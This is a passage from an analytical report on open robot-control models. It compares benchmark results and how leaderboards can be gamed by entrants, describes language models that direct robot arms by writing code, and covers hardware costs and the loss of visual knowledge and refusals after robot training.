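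The policies that used FAST's compressed action tokens did best at picking and placing because they followed instructions more precisely. The flow-matching policies were better at continuous motions such as wiping. The policies that used plain binning, OpenVLA's method, did badly at nearly everything and often didn't move.

The strongest policy was a version of π0 that used FAST. A language model summarised the evaluators' notes on it, with references to the recordings. Its typical failures were these:

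- It froze after one failed attempt, sometimes with the object still in the gripper.
- It carried the right object to the right place and never let go.
- It picked up a similar object instead, such as tape in place of a stapler.
- It could not keep an eraser pressed against a board or unscrew a bottle cap.
- It did one part of an instruction and left out the rest, as when it had to place a carrot and then fold a towel.
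- It moved when the instruction was to do absolutely nothing.

RoboArena ranks policies against each other, and a policy can win a comparison without completing the task. In one comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver, and the evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth near another object on the table. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. A high rank therefore means that a policy is better than the others in the pool, and the 2025 pool was not strong.

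### The manipulation of RoboArena in 2026

By 2026 a high place on RoboArena was worth money. On 3 June the Chinese start-up Spirit AI announced that its model, Spirit v1.6, had taken first place, and on the same day it announced a funding round of 1.5 billion yuan (about $222 million). According to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, the top three were:

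| Policy | Developer | Rating, early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.6 | Spirit AI | 1,924 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | NVIDIA | 1,881 |
| DreamZero | NVIDIA | 1,763 |

Spirit's 43-point lead over the runner-up corresponds to winning about 56% of their comparisons on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

A few days later, people in the field went through the 310 public records for Spirit v1.6. 钛媒体 reports that 72% of them came from two accounts registered at the end of May. One account tested the model 179 times and recorded a 97% win rate, and the other tested it 45 times and recorded 86.7%. NVIDIA tested the same model 21 times, and it lost every comparison. 钛媒体 does not say who ran the two accounts.

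Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's lead developers, wrote in mid-June that the organisers had seen some evidence of manipulation, partly thanks to reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark (Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). The organisers removed the suspicious data, and Spirit v1.6 disappeared from the main ranking. They also began to mark policies that had few comparisons.

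A double-blind test can still overstate a policy's win rate if evaluators drop comparisons that are going badly. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, some teams often did not finish the comparisons the server had assigned to them. A policy that wins half of its comparisons would show a win rate of 67% if half of its losses never reached the server.

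The blinding hides a policy's name from the evaluator, but the developer hosts the policy and can see when requests arrive, so somebody who controlled both the policy's server and an evaluator account would know which of the two policies was theirs. There is no public evidence that this happened in June. Atreya and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they hadn't studied evaluators who deliberately tamper with the results.

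Even if the volunteers are honest, there are too few of them. The 612 comparisons from 2025 covered 21 possible pairs of policies, or about 29 per pair. The pool of policies has grown a great deal since then, and *It Can Think* notes that confidence in many of the newer ratings is low as a result.

### RoboLab-120

NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 consists of 120 simulated tasks, most of which involve picking up objects and placing them somewhere. According to It Can Think, NVIDIA's staff, not volunteers, run the evaluations, which makes it hard to cheat the way somebody did on RoboArena but also keeps the number of entrants small.

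Most policies make ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in all. The table gives success rates from NVIDIA's leaderboard as of 5 December 2026 for the main VLAs, the main world-action models, and Lakeside, which NVIDIA puts in its own category. A task's difficulty level depends on how many steps and how much reasoning it requires.

| Policy | Type | All 120 tasks | 64 simple | 39 moderate | 17 complex |
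|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | Other | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World-action model | 46.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 42.9% | 49.1% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World-action model | 36.8% | 40.6% | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | World-action model | 25.7% | 26.1% | 30.0% | 14.1% |
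| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma with binning | VLA | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.0% |

Two systems in which a language model directs the robot are ahead of all of these, at 86.0% and 57.1%.

Four models in the table (π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and the binned model) started from the same released vision-language model, PaliGemma, but their scores range from 3.4% for the binned model to 28.0%. The difference therefore comes from the robot data, the training method and how each model produces movements.

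Larger models don't always score higher either. An entry called Cosmic, which combines conventional motion planning with pretrained models of only about 350 million parameters, scored 42.3%. NVIDIA counts that as a tie with the seven-billion-parameter FLUX 3 Action. However, Cosmic has the advantage of a depth camera, which most of the learned policies lack.

Several of the better policies do at least as well on moderate tasks as on simple ones, but worse on complex ones. π0.5's success rate falls from 31.5% to 13.5%, and the three weakest policies never completed a complex task in 170 attempts. NVIDIA also publishes a second score, which is higher than the success rate and seems to give credit for partial progress. π0.5 scores slightly better on complex tasks (44.1) than on simple ones (38.9) by this measure. It apparently completes some of the steps but not the whole task, which is consistent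 with the half-done instructions in RoboArena's notes.

Partial credit of this kind can make a policy look more useful than it is. BEHAVIOR, another simulated benchmark, ranks entries by the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot has met. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* argues that this is a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies than counting full successes. That is probably right for weak policies, but the full success rate matters more to someone who needs the robot to finish the task.

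NVIDIA also groups the tasks by the ability they require. π0.5 succeeded in 33.8% of tasks that involve counting, spatial relations or combinations of objects. Its success rate was 23.8% on tasks that involve picking out objects by colour, size or meaning, and 21.8% on tasks that involve stacking objects, turning them or working out how to handle them. Praxis-1 and BiMind v0.5 also did best on the first group, by about ten percentage points or more. This is a little surprising, since vision-language backbones are supposed to be good at telling objects apart.

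The complex category has only 17 tasks, so doing well on a single task can raise a policy's score by almost six points. Praxis-1 scored 40.0% in this category and BiMind v0.5 scored 32.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The overall scores, based on all 1,200 attempts, are more reliable, but the three-point gap between the two policies is still too small to show which is better.

NVIDIA reports that its simulated ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, which comes from real robots, and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy is above DreamZero in both. A simulator can put policies in the right order and still get their success rates wrong, so π0.5's 28.0% may not match its success rate in a real kitchen. NVIDIA has paused new entries while it revises its submission process.

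### Real-robot tests

Real-robot benchmarks are more expensive and less common than simulated ones because they need robots, rooms and people to reset the objects. RoboChallenge's Table30, a set of 30 tabletop tasks, is one of the few that many companies enter. In early 2026, the Chinese company Dexmal's model DM0 scored 37.3% on Table30, against 17.7% for π0.5.

The lead has changed often since then. DoNews' *满屏“全球第一”，具身智能吹出了多少“泡沫”？* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title mocks the many "world first" claims, reports that models from Spirit AI, GigaAI, Boston Dynamics and Robotera held first place within half a year. The ranking doesn't show whether this turnover reflects fast progress, small differences between the models, or entrants getting better at these 30 tasks in particular.

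Companies also choose which rankings to enter. By August there were more than 20 rankings of robot models, and a company that enters several and publicises only its best result will look stronger than it is, even if every score is accurate. DoNews points out that a firm can also win one track of a benchmark and leave the track's name out of its announcement. The same article reports claims from people in the industry that some media outlets design rankings around the strengths of a paying company.

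The best success rate is much lower on RoboDojo, a harder test with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots. In August 2026 the top model succeeded 12.8% of the time on the real-robot tasks, according to *“世界第一”成标配 具身大模型榜单林立背后的含金量几何？*, an article in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报). Guo Tao, an AI specialist interviewed by the newspaper, says that some firms tune their hardware as well as their models, adjusting joint damping and arm speed to suit a particular test. If so, even real-robot scores may overstate how well a model would work on a different arm.

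The share of tasks that robots can do reliably is growing. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, tracks five benchmarks over time. In August 2025 the best policy completed 17% of the benchmarks' tasks at least four times out of five. A year later the figure was 25%, and by late November 2026 it was 43%. Playground attributes most of the recent jump in its ratings to general language models that control a robot by writing code. Dedicated robot models are still improving at about the rate of the past two years.

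## Language models that direct robots by writing code or calling robot policies

A language model can also control a robot without any training on robot movements. It receives an instruction and either camera images or a written description of the scene, then writes a short program that moves the arm. It checks the result and writes another program. This kind of system is called an agentic controller.

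The model needs software called a harness to connect it to the robot. The harness runs the model's code and gives the model functions to call. Depending on the harness, these functions may find objects in an image, compute joint angles, choose a grasp or run a ready-made VLA.

### One task in eight turns

Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, trace one complete attempt at a RoboLab-120 task with AMP1, a harness they built at Apple. The language model was Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, and the task was to put a banana in a bowl. In each turn, the model wrote and ran some Python code:

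1. It read the instruction, listed the objects that the harness had detected, and displayed two camera views.
2. It fitted a box around the banana's measured 3D points and looked up the height of the table.
3. It planned a grasp. The centre of a curved banana can lie outside the fruit, so it aimed for the nearest measured point. A preview showed that the gripper would touch both the banana and the table.
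4. It raised the grasp slightly to clear the table, then moved the arm.
5. The wrist camera showed the banana between the fingers, so it closed the gripper and lifted.
6. The gripper had closed further during the lift, which suggested that the banana had slipped or turned. The model located the bowl again and planned a path above its rim.
7. It estimated that the banana now hung about 7 cm below the gripper, allowed for this, and lowered the banana over the bowl.
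8. It opened the gripper, and the banana dropped in.

Each movement was a list of gripper positions with arrival times and open or close commands. AMP1 converted the list into joint angles and rejected any motion that was out of reach or too fast. It had no functions for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model had to work out how to do these itself.

### What the two leading systems run on

AMP1 leads RoboLab-120 at 86.0%, and SenseNova-RoboRSI is second at 57.1%. AMP1 is only a harness, so its score depends on the language model inside it. Bagherieh and colleagues tried 13 models without giving any of them robot demonstrations. The table shows six of them.

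| Language model in AMP1 | Weights | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 12.8% |

Bagherieh and colleagues report that the SenseNova-RoboRSI leaderboard entry runs on OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, but *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes SenseNova-RoboRSI as a released 27-billion-parameter agent that uses stored skills and can call a VLA. The name may refer to two versions, so the 57.1% is weak evidence of what an open model can do.

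AMP1 also receives more information than most VLAs. It has depth images, exact camera positions and a 3D map of the objects, while π0.5 has only colour images and the robot's joint state. NVIDIA lists SenseNova-RoboRSI's inputs as colour images, the robot's state and an unexplained item marked "L", with no depth images.

The extra sensing explains little of AMP1's lead when the language model is strong. With colour images alone, Opus 5.5 still succeeded 75.8% of the time. It photographed the scene from several known gripper positions and calculated the camera's geometry from the pictures. Haiku 5.5 could not do this, and its success rate fell to 10.7%.

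On real robots, Bagherieh and colleagues tested each system in 108 attempts at 12 tasks the researchers chose. AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded 104 times, FLUX 3 Action 49 times and π0.5 30 times. The rules favoured AMP1, which could clear a safety stop after a collision and continue, while a stop ended the attempt for the other two. Without that advantage, AMP1 succeeded 94 times.

The language models in AMP1 devised movements that nobody had supplied, whereas RT-2 gained no new physical skills from web data. When an upside-down bowl was too wide to grip, the model slid a plate against the bin the bowl was lying on, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. It also used a wooden spoon to tip over a bottle that was out of reach.

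### Human-built building blocks

In *CaP-X* (2026), Fu, Yu and colleagues gave 12 language models the same tasks with different sets of functions to test how much the harness contributes. A high-level function might pick up a named object in one call. Low-level functions only do things like outline an object in an image or compute joint angles, and the model has to combine them.

Success rates fell as the team removed the high-level functions. With low-level functions and only one attempt at writing the program, no model matched programs written by human experts, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. Letting the model see the outcome and try again recovered much of the loss. The team's agent, CaP-Agent0, also reused helper functions from earlier successful programs and merged several candidate programs at each turn. It matched or beat the human programs on four of seven tasks.

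Newer models depend less on these aids. When Bagherieh and colleagues added ready-made grasping and placing routines to AMP1, the six weakest models improved by up to 17.6 points, while the four strongest got worse by up to 7.5 points. The routines retry a failed grasp internally and return only whether the grasp succeeded, so a strong model gets no information about what went wrong.

Camera images have likewise become more useful. In the CaP-X tests, showing models the raw images lowered their success, and a text description of what had changed worked better. In AMP1, replacing the images with text cut Opus 5.5 from 75.8% to 36.8%.

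Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open text-only model, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote programs, a simulator ran them, and training made the successful kinds of program more likely. The functions the programs called gave exact object positions during training but estimated them from camera data in the tests.

| Programs written by | Lift cube, simulated | Stack cubes, simulated | Wipe spill, simulated | Lift cube, real arm | Stack cubes, real arm |
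|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 25% | 4% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 80% | 44% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| Human experts | 93% | 73% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

The real arm was a Franka, tested with 25 attempts per task. The skill carried over from simulation because the model calls the same detection and motion functions in both settings and never handles pixels or joint commands. Stacking went better on the real arm than in simulation, but this was also true of the human-written programs, so the real setup was probably easier. The training covered only these three simple tasks.

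### Calling a VLA as a tool

A harness can also include a VLA among its functions. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that the CaP-X team proposes such hybrids, in which a coding agent handles the task logic and a VLA handles the fine movements.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic first had language models control a simulated Franka arm directly, sending one small gripper movement at a time, much as OpenVLA does. On 40 LIBERO tasks, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts, with Claude Mythos Preview performing best.

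They then added MolmoAct, an open VLA, which proposed each movement. The language model could accept the proposal, change it or replace it. Success rates rose greatly for every model, but none did as well as MolmoAct alone, partly because the models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, the strongest models sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model made 36 attempts, so these rates are rough.

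Simpler tools helped too. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the image to ask which object was there and how far away it was. Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a language model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot system.

Fan and colleagues collected results that support the same conclusion on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark with altered scenes and instructions. A fine-tuned π0.5 scored 12.8% on its own, while Claude Opus 4.7 directing a π0.5 scored 87.7%. A pair of open models, Qwen3.5-9B directing a version of π0.5 improved by reinforcement learning, scored 81.3%, although the pair's developers had trained the Qwen model for that role.

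How the VLA connects to the language model also matters. In *InteractVLA* (2026), GPT-6 Astra sent a VLA explicit targets and received readable movement paths in return. This system scored 48.6% on RoboDojo, compared with 31.4% for another system that pairs an agent with a VLA. An agent with no VLA scored 39.0%, so adding a poorly connected VLA can lower performance.

Long tasks remain difficult. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that VLA skills that work on their own are less reliable in sequence, when each must start from wherever the last one left the robot and the objects.

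### Combining published parts

These results show that developers can retrofit a language model to control robots without changing its weights. OpenVLA's developers changed all of Llama 2's weights, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 64.9% in AMP1 with its weights unchanged. That is ahead of every VLA and world-action model on RoboLab-120, although Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had more sensing than most of them. VLAs such as MolmoAct are also published, so someone can connect one to a capable open language model without training either.

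A model can therefore get better at controlling robots after its release, as other people write better harnesses. The effect can be large. Opus 5.5, a closed model, succeeded 25.3% of the time on 30 RoboLab tasks in Astranomy, an NVIDIA harness built around GPT-6 Astra, and 84.7% of the time on the same tasks in AMP1. In Astranomy, the model chooses one small movement at a time and can't run code.

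One model's saved work can help another. Bagherieh and colleagues let models practise RoboDojo's simulated tasks and save notes and code for later attempts. Opus 5.5 improved from 26.4% to 84.1%, using the best of five practice runs for each task. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 19.3% after its own practice and 45.4% with the files Opus 5.5 had saved.

This route works much less well for weak models. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, completed none of their LIBERO tasks by writing code. They raised its success rate to 55.4% by fine-tuning it on examples generated with GPT-6 Astra, then to 73.8% with reinforcement learning. The resulting model runs without a VLA or a closed model, and they released its weights. On RoboDojo, which uses two unfamiliar arms, its success rate was 0.8%. Llama 2 is older and weaker at programming than any of the models here, so a harness alone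 would probably give it little ability to control a robot.

AgileX Robotics' *OpenClawPi* offers ready-made skills for arm control, grasping and vision that plug into OpenClaw, an open framework for AI agents. Its setup instructions recommend free model options such as Qwen.

### Slow reactions and simulated tests

In Apple's real-robot trials, a successful AMP1 attempt took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds when the robot was not moving. FLUX 3 Action averaged 44 seconds on the attempts it completed. The success rates don't reflect this delay, because the five-minute limit on each trial did not count AMP1's reasoning time and RoboLab-120 pauses the simulation while the model reasons. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), agents that could reuse saved skills were slower still, averaging 12.5 minutes per LIBERO task with Claude Fable 5.1 and 17.1 minutes with GPT-6 Astra.

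AMP1 also cannot revise a movement once it has begun, so it is poorly suited to handling a rolling ball or a slipping glass. Legged robots are harder to control. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a walking robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one every few seconds. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

A pretrained walking policy keeps a robot balanced but does not navigate for it. The language models could use such a policy to walk a real four-legged robot to a marked table, with frequent errors, but none completed a loop of the office corridors. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, steered the robot toward the table's reflection in a glass door.

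Most of the high scores come from simulators, and RoboLab-120 gives AMP1 noiseless depth images and exact camera positions. *AgenticLab* (2026), an open platform for running vision-language models on physical robots, reports large gaps in real-world performance that simulated tests often miss. Apple's 108 attempts on real robots are the best evidence that the ability carries over from simulation, but they all used a closed model and one type of arm in one laboratory.

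## Robot arms, on-board computing and software tools as limits on spread

Someone who has downloaded an open robot model still needs a robot that accepts outside commands, a computer that can run the model fast enough, and software to connect the two. All of this can cost less than $1,000, but a robot at that price can lift only about half a kilogram.

### Hobby arms and research arms

The SO-101 is an open design for a small six-joint arm. The builder 3D-prints the structural parts and buys the motors. Robotics Center's *SO-101 Robot Arm*, a vendor's page, puts the cost at $100 to $200. Hugging Face's *SO-101* gives step-by-step assembly instructions and calls the arm the company's flagship robot. Many builders make two arms, a leader that a person moves by hand and a follower that copies it to do the task. Recording the follower produces demonstrations.

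Laboratories mostly use more expensive arms. The OpenVLA and RoboArena tests used Franka arms. The current research model in that line, the Franka Research 3, costs $29,218 from the reseller Vention and €30,199.90 including tax from a German shop (Funduinoshop, *Franka Research 3*). The maker sells it through direct enquiries.

| | SO-101 | Unitree R1 (humanoid) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) | Franka Research 3 |
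|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100–200 in parts | From $4,900 | From $13,500 | About $29,000 |
| Load per arm | 0.5 kg | About 2 kg | About 2 kg | 3 kg |
| Reach or arm length | 50 cm | 42 cm | 45 cm | 85.5 cm |
| Runs the buyer's own programs | Yes | Only the EDU version | Only the EDU version | Yes |

The SO-101 arm can lift about half a kilogram. How much Unitree's arms can lift depends heavily on how far they are extended.

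The Franka returns to a taught position to within 0.1 mm and has force sensors in every joint, which help with pushing and inserting. The SO-101's motors divide a full turn into 4,096 steps, so one step at the shoulder moves a fully extended gripper by about 0.8 mm. Play in the gears and bending in the plastic add to the error. A policy with a wrist camera can correct some of this as it goes, but it can't make the arm move in finer steps. The SO-101 can easily pick up a sponge but probably can't fit a close-tolerance part.

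### Cheap legged robots

Some legged robots sell for less than $5,000 before shipping. Unitree's R1 humanoid stands 1.23 m tall and costs $4,900 in its simplest version, plus $300 to $1,200 for shipping. CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) describes a two-armed version on a fixed or wheeled base. The US reseller RobotLAB lists Unitree's four-legged Go2 from $2,350 (*Unitree Go2 Quadruped Robot*).

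Most of these prices are for robots that will not run a downloaded model. Unitree advertises the R1's "fully open joint & sensor interfaces", but warns on the same page that only the EDU version, which it sells by quote, supports custom development. The ordinary R1 also comes without hands.

The programmable versions cost far more. RobotLAB sells R1 configurations for $6,870 to $32,900, and those at the upper end are EDU models with force-controlled hands. A page on MIT's wiki lists a $60,000 quote for a G1 EDU with three-fingered hands, bought in December 2025. That is more than four times the G1's advertised starting price.

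### Fitting the model on a processor

OpenVLA takes up 15 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and produces about six movements a second on an RTX 4090. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the weights less exact.

*OpenVLA* compares versions of a smaller, single-image-encoder variant of the model at different numerical precisions, with 80 attempts per version across eight tasks. The 16-bit version used 16.8 GB of memory and succeeded 71.3% of the time. The 8-bit version used 10.2 GB but succeeded only 58.1% of the time, while the 4-bit version used 7.0 GB and succeeded 71.9% of the time.

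The 8-bit version probably scored 13 points lower than the 16-bit one because it ran too slowly. On the Nvidia A5000 card used for the test, it produced 1.2 movements a second because the software spent extra time on conversions. The 4-bit version had much less data to move and produced 3 a second. The robot's demonstrations contained five movements a second, so the 8-bit version left 0.83 seconds between commands instead of 0.2. On recorded data, where speed doesn't matter, it predicted movements about as accurately as the 16-bit version. The 13-point drop is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain.

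This problem is harder for a robot that carries its own computer. In a Jetson AI Lab guide, also titled *OpenVLA*, the full model ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots, with 64 GB of memory. The model produced 1.19 movements a second at 16 bits, 2.12 at 8 bits and 2.97 at 4 bits, all below five a second. The 8-bit version was faster than the 16-bit one, whereas in the OpenVLA team's own tests 8-bit weights slowed the model on most GPUs. The guide used different software for its quantized versions, which may explain the difference.

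Newer models have eased the speed problem by predicting a whole chunk of movements at once, but many of them need more memory. NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard listed these figures on 5 December 2026:

| Open model | GPU memory | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Over 8 GB | 28.0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | 9.2 GB | 22.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 24 GB | 7.2% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 40 GB | 36.8% |
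| FLUX 3 Action | 69 GiB (74 GB) | 42.9% |
| Praxis-1 | About 70 GB | 46.2% |
| DreamZero | Two 80 GB GPUs | 25.7% |

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so π0.5 fits easily and the two best models in the table don't. Runway still says that Praxis-1 runs on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, and on Jetson Thor, a newer NVIDIA computer for robots. On the 5090 it presumably runs at lower precision or keeps part of the model in ordinary memory. Runway's announcement gives no speeds for either device. OpenVLA's 4-bit result suggests that lower precision could work, but OpenVLA is only about a quarter the size.

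The model can run on a computer separate from the robot, including one that belongs to another company. OpenVLA's code includes a server that sends movements to a robot over a network, and the company Reactor hosts Praxis-1. Running the model remotely suits a tabletop arm with a good connection much better than a robot that walks around.

### LeRobot and other shared tools

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source software for recording demonstrations, training policies and running them on robots. It supports the SO-101 directly. Runway's Praxis-1 release includes LeRobot support and code for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. A shared data format should prevent some of the mismatched movement rates and badly scaled numbers that can ruin an adaptation.

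Public recordings from cheap arms, such as those released with MolmoAct2, reduce the work of collecting data, and simulators can multiply a small set of recordings. MimicGen takes as few as ten demonstrations and adapts them to new object positions. In the Jetson guide, it generated 2,500 demonstrations of stacking blocks at 10 to 15 seconds each, which adds up to roughly 7 to 10 hours of computing. The original OpenVLA weights never succeeded in MimicGen's simulated tasks, but after fine-tuning on the generated data, the model stacked the blocks in 86 of 100 attempts. The simulator waited for the model before each movement, so this success rate doesn't show how the model would do at two or three movements a second on a real arm.

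Use of the SO-101 arm is hard to measure. In a snapshot at least six months old, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 3,001 stars and 236 forks (copies made by other users) for the arm's design repository. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of arms built, and one person may build several arms without starring or forking the repository.

### A complete setup for $914

XLeRobot is an open design for a wheeled household robot with two SO-101 arms. Its *Bill of Material* prices the basic version at about $660 for a builder who already has a laptop. The example below adds what someone would need to train it with SmolVLA, Hugging Face's small VLA.

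| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Robot parts, with one colour camera | $660 |
| Raspberry Pi, a small computer that rides on the robot | $79 |
| 12 motors for two leader arms, at $13.89 each | $167 |
| Four hours on a rented A100, at $2 an hour | $8 |
| **Total** | **$914** |

The motor price is Robotics Center's listed price for the follower arm's motors; the leader arm uses some motors with different gearing. The total excludes the laptop, 3D printing, tools, shipping and tax. A depth camera would add $220. SmolVLA's weights take up about 0.9 GB at 16-bit precision, so an ordinary laptop has enough memory for the model.

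The builder also needs about an hour and a half to assemble the arms, and then has to record the 50 or so demonstrations that Hugging Face recommends. Even then the policy may not work. Hochedel and Lalonde never got stable control from OpenVLA on an industrial arm that cost far more than this setup.

### How many robots there are

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world had 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

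Sales of professional service robots reached almost 250,000 in 2025. Nearly half of these move goods around, a job that often needs no arm.

Humanoids are a much smaller group, and counts of them differ. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That count includes only robots taller than 140 cm, which excludes the G1 and the R1. Unitree (2026) stated that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year.

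Humanoid robot shipments have since risen to about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which also reports a projection of 60,000 for the whole year. TechNode attributes 8,400 of the first-half shipments to AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives AgiBot's own figure as 9,700, or 43.1% of the market, which implies a world total of about 22,500. Unitree, the other large maker, says it had produced about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

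These counts include many machines that could not run an open model as sold. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed program and would need cameras and new control software. The federation says many humanoids still depend on a remote human operator.

### Hardware or reliability

One view is that robots are now the main limit on how far open robot models spread, so the models will spread at the pace of robot production. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, but each robot has to be manufactured, shipped and repaired. A programmable humanoid costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the most successful open models need more memory than a gaming graphics card has.

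That pace is increasing, and prices could fall further. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reports that Unitree cut its pre-tax price from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months and still earned an estimated gross margin of 67% on the G1. If both figures describe the same robot, it costs about $9,000 to make.

The other view is that the robots are already good enough for many jobs, and that the policies are the limit. The best evidence is Apple's real-robot trials, because every system used the same type of arm. AMP1, in which a language model writes code for the arm, succeeded about twice as often as FLUX 3 Action, so FLUX 3 Action was limited by its policy, not the arm. However, AMP1 was much slower and had depth images.

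It is harder to tell whether a shortage of robots also limits training data. More robots in use could mean more recordings to train on, but Xiaomi gathered most of its data with handheld grippers and no robot. Runway reports that ordinary web video worked as well for pretraining as video of remotely operated robots, and concludes that the bottleneck is now how much general video a model can learn from. Runway's main business is video models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

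The obstacles the federation lists for humanoids are safety standards, training and maintenance costs, a weak business case, and handling that isn't yet robust. SemiAnalysis says Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability and for being of little use outside research and entertainment. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of humanoid shipments in early 2026, which suggests that use outside research and entertainment may be growing, although "commercial" can include robots that perform for visitors.

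For light tabletop work, reliability seems to limit spread more than hardware does, since a robot can be bought for $914 and the open policies aren't dependable even on a $29,000 arm. Hardware matters more for jobs that need strength, fine precision or legs. If someone published a dependable policy, it could spread faster than new robots are built, because 5 million industrial robots already exist. Standard Bots, one of Runway's launch partners, has already run Praxis-1 on a six-joint industrial arm.

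## What robot training does to a model's knowledge and refusals, and what release tests covered

A dependable open robot policy would do whatever its user asked unless something in or around the model prevented it. The vision-language models these policies are built on start with broad knowledge, and some related models have also learned to refuse harmful requests. Robot training often destroys the ability to answer questions. Refusal behavior, where it existed, has mostly not carried over to the robot policies.

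### Why training on movements erases other abilities

OpenVLA's training counted only errors on action tokens, so each step adjusted the weights to make the recorded movement more probable. The model used the same weights to describe pictures, and nothing in the training penalised changes that ruined this ability. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

Several teams have measured how robot training affects a model's knowledge by asking a robot model and the model it came from the same questions about pictures. *Actions as Language* (2025) tested OpenVLA. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B after training it on robot data alone. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Physical Intelligence's models.

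| Robot model | Starting model | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after robot training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Saying whether an object is present (POPE) | 88.87 | 0.04 |
| π0-FAST | PaliGemma | Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 8.2 |

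OpenVLA scored zero on 10 of the 12 tests in *Actions as Language*, but these zeros probably overstate the loss of knowledge. It scored 0.04% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had almost stopped producing usable answers. A model that answers every question with movement tokens scores zero even if its inner layers still represent cats and dogs differently.

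*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic by topic. OpenVLA did much worse on almost every topic, with the largest drops for traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather. Only colour showed no drop. The likely reason for this pattern is that robot recordings contain many coloured objects and few traffic signs.

The vision encoder loses detail as well. According to *MAPS* (2025), an earlier study found that depth estimates from DINOv2, one of OpenVLA's two image encoders, became flat and uniform after robot training. Yet the OpenVLA team's policies did badly with a frozen encoder. Both findings could hold if training improves the encoder for the recorded scenes but discards detail needed in unfamiliar ones.

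### Protecting the backbone

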